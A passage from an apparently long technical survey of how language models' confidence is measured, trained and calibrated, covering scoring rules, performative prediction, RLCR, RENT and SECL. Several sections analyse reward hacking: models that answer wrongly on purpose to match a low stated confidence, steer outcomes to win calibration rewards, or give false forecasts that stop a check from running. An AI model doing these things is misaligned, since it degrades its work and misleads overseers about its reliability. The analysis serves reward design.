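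Corrective feedback carries information mainly about earlier answers. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) showed six models a series of word pairs. The user supplied the second word in some pairs, and the model made it up in the others. Later, the model had to identify where each word came from and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. In half of the sessions, the model received feedback after each judgement on whether it was correct.

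Feedback reduced the odds of a higher confidence rating by 14%, with larger reductions in longer sessions and for words the model had made up. Average accuracy was about the same without feedback (57.4%) as with it (56.6%). Lower confidence may still have been appropriate, since feedback showing that more than 40% of answers are wrong is a reason to lower confidence in all of them.

But feedback didn't make the models' confidence ratings better at separating correct judgements from incorrect ones. Ratings were 0.06 points higher for correct judgements than for incorrect ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with it. In sessions with 20 trials, feedback made Llama 3.3 70B better at identifying the source of a word, but its confidence ranked correct and incorrect judgements worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.34.

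### Growing certainty in repetitive text

Reasoning models sometimes get stuck repeating the same passage, particularly when they always choose the most probable next token. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found that one small model did this in 30% of its answers to problems from a high-school mathematics contest. The next-token probabilities look fairly normal at the start of a loop, but as the text repeats, the model assigns increasing probability to continuing the repetition.

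Pipis and colleagues trained a small model on paths through a network of points. Each path began at a start point, went to a junction and continued along a branch towards a goal, but at every point it had a 30% chance of returning to the start. In one version of the training data, one path in a thousand only went back and forth between the start and the junction. With these paths included, the model's probability of turning back at the junction rose towards 1 as it repeated the loop. Without them, the probability stayed roughly constant.

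Under Bayes' rule, even a perfect learner would show this increase. In an ordinary example, the path goes from the start to the junction with probability 0.7 and turns back with probability 0.3, so it completes a loop with probability 0.21, while in a looping example it always completes the loop. Each completed loop is therefore evidence that the current path is one of the rare looping examples. The correct probability of turning back rises from 0.30 on the first visit to the junction to 0.39 after three loops and 0.96 after six.

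A looping model's certainty is about the next token, not the answer, but it still lowers token entropy. A gate that triggers extra computation at high-entropy tokens would therefore tend not to trigger during a loop, when extra computation is most needed.

Some of the model's preferences persist because of how it learned the task, not because it rereads its own text. In a related task, the model's most probable choice at the junction was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. Its second choice was the same on 60% of them, even though the model hadn't taken that branch and so hadn't reinforced it by writing it down.

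### Why confidence rises in some experiments and falls in others

These experiments differ in what the model rereads, whether that text contains evidence, and how the researchers measured confidence. *Beyond Accuracy* isn't in the table below because a rise in ECE doesn't show whether confidence rose or fell.

| Text added to the context | New evidence? | Measure of confidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
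| The model's answer and elaborations | no | stated number | down 3 points in Claude, almost none in two other models |
| The model's first answer | no | token probability | up 21 points |
| An adviser's disagreement | yes | token probability | down, by more than Bayes' rule allows |
| Speeches from both sides of a debate | arguments | stated number | up 7 to 11 points |
| Shakespeare | no | stated category or number | up |
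| Verdicts on earlier judgements | about general accuracy | stated rating | down |
| Repeated passages | no | next-token probability | up, towards 1 |

Even within one conversation, whether a model's confidence rises or falls can depend on how it is measured. *Not One Belief* (2026) compared the probability of a model's answer with its stated confidence in follow-up turns on trivia questions. In 172 of 200 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, the answer's probability rose while stated confidence stayed the same or fell. Other models showed different patterns, but their two measures also disagreed. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, offers the explanation that token probabilities follow the evidence for an answer, whereas stated confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit to one. This fits the Shakespeare experiment, where the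 model gave higher ratings and also finished its reasoning sooner. Claude's small drop and Gemma's 21-point rise may therefore not be changes in the same quantity.

The task also affects how confidence changes. A debate requires the model to argue that its side is right, while asking it to name the weakest part of an answer encourages doubt. On easy factual questions, confidence may already be too close to 100% to rise much. These differences could explain much of the disagreement between studies, but nobody has varied them one at a time with the same models and questions.

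The studies also measure confidence in different answers. The latitude experiment always measured confidence in the model's first answer, so disagreement lowered it. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) instead measured confidence in the current answer after users had sent persuasive messages, and found that models became more overconfident. In many of the cases where confidence rose, the model had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Both results can occur in the same conversation. If persuasion moves 80% of the probability from answer A to answer B, confidence in A drops sharply while the user sees B presented with high confidence. Software that retries only when confidence in the current answer is low would accept B.

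## Training a model on its own confidence

Training on confidence affects all of a model's later answers, not just those in one conversation. What the model learns depends on the reward, the number that training is meant to increase. The Brier score with its sign reversed is a natural choice, because a forecaster gets the best average Brier score by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property "proper". The property holds only if the report doesn't change the outcome.

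### When the best-scoring report is wrong

Suppose accuracy rises with the reported confidence, with a(c) = 0.3 + 0.5c. The only correct report is 0.60. The average Brier score is

a(c)(1 − c)² + (1 − a(c))c² = 0.3 − 0.1c,

so it keeps improving as the report rises. The correct report gets 0.24. A report of 1.00 raises accuracy to 0.80 and gets 0.20, the best score available, although the report is 20 points too high. Training on this score would favour overconfidence.

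In the self-defeating case a(c) = 0.9 − 0.5c, the correct report and its score are again 0.60 and 0.24. The best-scoring report is 0.575, where accuracy is about 0.61 and the score is 0.239, so training would make the model slightly underconfident.

Both results follow from splitting the Brier score into two parts:

a(1 − a) + (c − a)².

The first part measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the second how wrong the report is. Near a correct report, a small change in c barely affects the second part, so the first part determines the direction of training. It shrinks as accuracy moves away from 50%. With a(c) = 0.2 + 0.5c, the correct report is 0.40, but the best-scoring report is zero, which lowers accuracy from 40% to 20%. The reward would make the model less accurate because its outcomes are easier to predict when it fails more often.

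*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the response curve is smooth and drawn at random under mild conditions, the best-scoring report is almost never correct, unless it lies at the edge of the scale. It also shows that for a yes-or-no forecast and the Brier score, the error is at most the curve's steepest slope times the report's distance from 0.50. In the first example, this bound is 25 points and the actual error is 20. In 948 simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring report was on average 0.10 away from the true distribution.

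For yes-or-no forecasts, other scoring rules can make the error arbitrarily small. On the first curve, an exponential rule can lower the best report to 0.62, where accuracy is 0.61. But under that rule, the same small misreport is penalized about 4,000 times as heavily near two thirds as near one half, so a model would learn little about probabilities near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with such a tight guarantee is similarly unbalanced, and that no rule can give the guarantee for three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a more specific model of yes-or-no forecasts.

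The training method matters as well as the score. Suppose the model on the first curve reports 0.60 in half of its attempts and 0.90 in the other half. When it reports 0.90, it is right 75% of the time and its average Brier score is 0.21, which is better than the 0.24 it gets when it reports 0.60. Reinforcement learning makes high-reward outputs more likely, so it would make 0.90 more common. An engineer recalibrating from the same logs would replace 0.90 with 0.75, then with 0.675, and eventually reach 0.60. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that methods like recalibration lead to correct reports because they hold the outcomes fixed while adjusting the report.

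### Forecasting the result of each response

Another approach is to have the model give a separate confidence for each action the software might take. With the double-check gate and its threshold of 0.70, no single confidence was correct, but "75% if checked, 60% if not" is correct whatever the software does, because the confidence affects accuracy only by triggering the check. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a correct conditional forecast of this type always exists if the stated condition accounts for all of the forecast's influence on the outcome. A gate can meet this requirement, but it is harder to meet when a model reads its own confidence, because that number may affect the answer in ways nobody has listed.

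A correct conditional forecast may not get the best score. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time unchecked and 50% of the time when checked, and the software runs the check whenever the model forecasts higher accuracy with it. Correct forecasts trigger the check and get a Brier score of 0.25. If the model instead forecasts 5% accuracy with the check, the check never runs and the score improves to 0.09. The score doesn't penalize the false forecast because no outcome tests it. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee correct forecasts for every possible way of acting on them.

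They offer two remedies. The first rewards the forecaster mainly for the result of the decision, plus a small fraction of an ordinary score. Here, the reward could be 1 for a right answer plus 0.3 × (1 − Brier score). Honest forecasts then receive 0.50 + 0.225 = 0.725, and the false claim receives 0.10 + 0.273 = 0.373. The fraction must be smaller than the gap between the two options, here 0.40, or the forecaster might again gain from steering the decision. This remedy also requires software that always picks the option with the best forecast.

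The second remedy charges the forecaster only for (c − a)², the error in the report. On the curve a(c) = 0.3 + 0.5c, this penalty is zero at 0.60 and 0.04 at 1.00, so the correct report wins. Nobody knows a directly, but n answers with the same report, of which a share p̂ are right, give the estimate

(p̂ − c)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

If eight of ten answers reported at 1.00 are right, the estimate is 0.022. A single batch can be far off, but the estimate averages 0.04 over many batches. However, the penalty doesn't distinguish between correct reports. On the S-shaped curve, the fixed points at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 all get a perfect score, so nothing moves the model towards 0.80, where it gets the most answers right.

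### Whether confidence comes before or after the answer

When a model writes its confidence after an answer, the confidence can't change that answer, so the response curve for it is flat and the Brier score again rewards honesty. Both worked cases can apply if the model writes its confidence first, because it then conditions on that confidence when it produces the answer.

An agent can state its confidence after one step and before the next. Hathidara's agent, for example, learns to state its confidence in the whole task, so early in a run it has yet to take most of the actions that will decide the outcome. If the stated confidence stays in the context, it can change those actions.

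When a model states its confidence after its answer, that answer can't be conditioned on the stated confidence, but training on the confidence can still change the model's answers through the weights. If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can get a perfect score by answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that larger models in particular may exploit calibration-only rewards in this way.

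### Confidence as the reward

The simplest way to train a model on its own confidence is to reward confidence without checking correctness. RENT, the method in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewards a response for low average token entropy. The model writes several responses to a problem, and an algorithm called GRPO makes those with above-average reward more likely. The model doesn't state its confidence, so the estimate can affect the model only through changes to its weights.

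The researchers trained six models on five benchmarks without using the correct answers. On every benchmark except GSM8K, they trained and tested on the same problems. The next table shows the percentage of problems Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly, with three other rewards for comparison: one for putting the answer in the expected format, a random one, and one for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers.

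| Benchmark | Before | Format | Random | Majority | Low entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.6 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.1 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 76.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| AMC (competition problems) | 42.3 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 | 51.8 |
| AIME (harder competition problems) | 11.0 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 17.2 | 27.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.1 | 33.8 | 34.2 | 34.6 | 36.5 |

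Across all models and benchmarks, the entropy reward beat the format reward in 25 of 30 comparisons and lost the other five by less than a point, so better formatting doesn't explain most of the gains. The large lead on AIME is less impressive because the test has only 30 problems, and the lead over the majority reward is about three of them.

Accuracy can rise in this way even if the model learns nothing new. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model gives one a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. The favoured answer is right on 70% of the questions. Sampling from these probabilities gives 54% right answers. If training pushes the favoured answer's probability to 1, accuracy rises to 70%, but confidence rises to 100% on every question. ECE goes from 0.10 to 0.30, and AUROC falls from 0.69 to 0.50. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* treats the joint rise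 of accuracy and confidence during training as support for the reward. Both would also rise in this example, even though confidence no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Longer training can damage accuracy too. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compares five rewards based on a model's own confidence and finds that such rewards eventually cause a collapse, whatever the training settings. The form of the collapse depends on the reward's formula. Multiplying the probabilities of all tokens favours short answers, because ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, while five give 0.59. Averaging over tokens favours repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Adding 400 repeated tokens at 0.02 nats to a 100-token response with an average entropy of 0.5 nats lowers the average to 0.116 without improving the answer. A majority-vote reward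 was among the slowest to degrade and didn't collapse within one pass through the training data.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of a loop. It trained a model on the model's own majority answers, and accuracy improved at first, then fell sharply. The majority answers had been getting less accurate before the fall, so the model was learning from increasingly bad labels. Removing the wrong labels kept training stable. Finding those labels requires the true answers, so the experiment explains the collapse but doesn't offer a way to train when the true answers are unavailable.

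Some models may avoid collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to coupling between problems, where training on one shifts the answers to others, and predicts that models with high enough initial confidence are stable. In its tests of 18 configurations with confident starting models, each run 16 times, the model's answer did not change on any problem and accuracy stayed at 80%, even when training lasted up to ten times as long. But a stable model can still be miscalibrated. If the reward keeps pushing confidence towards 100% while accuracy stays at 80%, the model ends up 20 points overconfident.

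### Scoring stated confidence against correctness

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It gives a model no reason to distinguish a lucky guess from a well-supported answer. Damani and colleagues add the Brier score to it. For stated confidence q and outcome Y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

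Y − (q − Y)².

In RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and then states its confidence q. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states q = p, its average reward is p². The reward therefore rises with the chance of being right, and the model gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose. This depends on the Brier score. With a logarithmic score, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, would get an average reward of −0.07, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence.

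Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They left out one or both of the necessary paragraphs for two thirds of the questions, so the model often had reason to be unsure. The classifier in the table is a second model they trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

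| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The RLVR model gets the same scores as a model that reports 100% confidence every time. Its ECE still fell during training, because accuracy rose by 23 points while confidence had little room to rise. On the other datasets, accuracy barely changed and ECE got worse. RLCR reduced ECE to nearly zero on the questions it was trained for, with accuracy about one point lower, but ECE was still 0.21 on the other datasets.

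Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from writing about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip its analysis, ECE rose only to 0.09. When they asked the RLVR model to write one, its ECE was still 0.34.

Their proof that the reward favours both accuracy and honesty assumes that each answer has a fixed chance of being right, whatever confidence the model states. That is reasonable when the model states its confidence after answering. If it stated its confidence first, adding the correctness reward could increase the distortion. On the curve a(c) = 0.3 + 0.5c, the average reward would be 0.6c, which is still highest at a confidence of 1.00. On a(c) = 0.9 − 0.5c, it would be 1.8c − 2c², which is highest at 0.45. Accuracy would then be 67.5%, so the model would be more than 22 points underconfident, compared with less than four points under the Brier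 score alone.

Rewarding accuracy and calibration together may also slow learning on difficult questions. At stated confidence q, the reward is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, a difference of 2q. If the model honestly reports 0.05 on a difficult question, getting it right adds only 0.10 to the reward, compared with 1.90 at a confidence of 0.95. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports a trade-off between accuracy and calibration in combined methods and attributes it to conflicting training gradients. Its own method trains confidence separately, with the share of right answers in a group as the target. The conflict seems mild in the experiments of Damani and colleagues, where RLCR lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on the multi-paragraph questions and 0.2 points on mathematics. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the combined approach by using stated confidence in the reasoning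 as well as in the final prediction. Order matters again if the model states its confidence in the reasoning before it answers.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, compared confidence stated at the end of a response with a warning given during the reasoning. For the first, they used the same reward as Damani and colleagues, 2q − q² for right answers and −q² for wrong ones, and the model again stated its confidence after its answer. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Always reporting 35.8% would give a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained model did more than report its average accuracy. Before training, the model gave a confidence above 0.7 for 88.6% of its wrong answers, and afterwards for only 3.9%.

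For the second, the model learned to write an "uncertain" marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer lost 2 points without it and scored 0 with it. If the marker has no effect on the answer, writing it pays when

3.5p > 5p − 2(1 − p),

or when the chance p of a right answer is below about 57%. But the marker comes before the answer and can change it. If writing it made the model more careful and raised accuracy by 10 points, the threshold would rise to 67%, and the marker would no longer mean the same thing.

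After this training, average accuracy over six datasets rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the gain may have little to do with recognizing uncertainty. Scoring required a proper answer line, and the share of responses with one rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. If every response without that line was counted as wrong, accuracy among the rest was about 30% before training and 29% after. Warnings improved more clearly, with the share of wrong answers accompanied by a marker rising from 38% to 59%. An experimenter could test whether the marker also changes answers by continuing the same unfinished reasoning with and without it.

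### Recalibrating the model while it answers questions

A model can also learn to copy a better confidence estimate that it produces itself. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this, SECL, which updates a model while it works through a series of questions. The model states its confidence alongside each answer. SECL then uses a separate prompt to ask the model whether the answer is correct, and records the probability of the token "True". It compares this probability with those for several alternative answers, because models tend to judge any answer they see as correct.

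If this self-check differs enough from the stated confidence, a small weight update moves the stated confidence towards it. Each update's target is at most 7.5 points from the stated confidence, so a model that states 90% and gets a self-check of 30% trains towards 82.5%. To save computation, a detector turns training on for 50 questions when a change in token entropy suggests that the type of question has changed. The models trained on only 6% to 26% of the questions.

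Hedna and colleagues tested four small models on 2,000 questions about mathematics, general knowledge, science and common misconceptions. ECE fell by 56% to 78%. The last column shows the Brier score a model would get if it always reported its average accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score after SECL | Brier score, constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 → 0.050 | 0.510 → 0.587 | 0.241 | 0.244 |
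| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 → 0.083 | 0.684 → 0.643 | 0.222 | 0.229 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 → 0.056 | 0.558 → 0.548 | 0.254 | 0.250 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 → 0.110 | 0.600 → 0.521 | 0.251 | 0.223 |

The trained confidence was therefore little better than a constant in the two Llama models and worse than a constant in the other two. It also ranked answers less well than the self-check used to train it, which had AUROCs of 0.650 to 0.718. A gate that chooses which answers to verify would work better with the self-check, but the self-check needs extra model runs for every question.

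SECL needs no answer key during the updates, but Hedna and colleagues probably used one to set it up. The self-check has an adjustable setting, and for each model they chose the tested value with the lowest ECE, which can't be calculated without knowing which answers are right. For Llama 3.2-3B, another tested value would have made the self-check no better calibrated than the original stated confidence.

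Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point overall, so the improvement came from changing the confidence and not the answers. The self-check always uses the original weights, so the updates can't shift their own target, as they could in the majority-answer training that collapsed.

The results also depended heavily on the training target. When Hedna and colleagues replaced the self-check with the agreement among ten sampled answers, ECE rose to 0.432, much worse than the 0.170 without training. They attribute this to the model faithfully copying an overconfident signal. But the agreement score had an ECE of only 0.093 when used directly, so copying alone can't explain the result, and the training must have added errors.

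The gains also depended on the order of the questions. When the order of the four subjects was reversed, ECE fell by 60% in the smaller Llama model but by only 16% in the larger one. In a run with 4,000 questions, Phi's ECE was worse with SECL (0.259) than without it (0.192), although its AUROC improved from 0.593 to 0.712. In a fifth model, Qwen 2.5-3B, the self-check was less well calibrated than the stated confidence, so SECL had no better signal to train on.

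### Matching the description to the behaviour

*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general goal of training models so that their descriptions of themselves match what they do. In one example, calibration, the model states a probability q that it will answer a question correctly, then answers the question N times, and a scoring rule compares q with the share of right answers. Unlike in RLCR, the model states its confidence before it answers. An outside source must supply the correct answers, since the model can't determine them by comparing its own outputs.

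Pres and colleagues distinguish training that moves a model's description towards its behaviour from training that moves its behaviour towards the description. Calibration is meant to be the first kind, but rewarding a match between the two doesn't enforce this. If q is the model's stated confidence and p is its accuracy, the penalty (q − p)² falls as fast when p moves towards q as when q moves towards p. A model that states 50% and is right 80% of the time could close the gap by raising its stated confidence to 80%, or by making more mistakes until it was right only 50% of the time. If training moved both equally, they would meet at 65%, and the model would lose 15 percentage points of accuracy.

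The danger is greater for underconfident models because accuracy is easier to lower than to raise. When a model is overconfident, lowering its stated confidence is usually easier than raising its accuracy to match. But any model can make its confidence match its accuracy perfectly by predicting that it will fail and then answering incorrectly.

The number of repeated answers affects how attractive that is. The average squared difference between q and the observed share of right answers is

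(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/N.

With one answer per question, this penalty is the Brier score. An honest model with 60% accuracy averages a penalty of 0.24, while a model that predicts it will fail and always does gets zero. With ten answers per question, the honest model's average penalty falls to 0.024. More answers reduce the reward for being predictable, but the honest model never does better than the one that fails on purpose.

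Pres and colleagues note that consistency training can have degenerate solutions, such as a model so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They suggest combining it with ordinary training for useful answers. Rewarding correct answers would remove the incentive to fail deliberately, but it would also reward the model for steering. With many answers per question, the combined reward is close to p − (q − p)², where p is the model's accuracy and q is its reported confidence. On the curve a(c) = 0.3 + 0.5c, the correct report of 0.60 receives a reward of 0.60, while a report of 1.00 receives 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76.

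Training can avoid both problems by treating the answers as fixed when it updates the stated confidence. The model would state its confidence and answer with that number in its context, and the update would then move only the stated confidence towards the observed accuracy. This is the engineer's recalibration again, and it converges to 0.60 on both of this section's main curves. But the stated confidence and the answers depend on the same weights, so updating one can still change the other. A developer therefore has to compare accuracy on the same questions before and after training, because ECE can also fall when accuracy gets worse. In the example of a model that states 50% and is right 80% of the time, ECE falls from 0.30 to zero whether its stated confidence rises to 80% or its accuracy falls to 50%.
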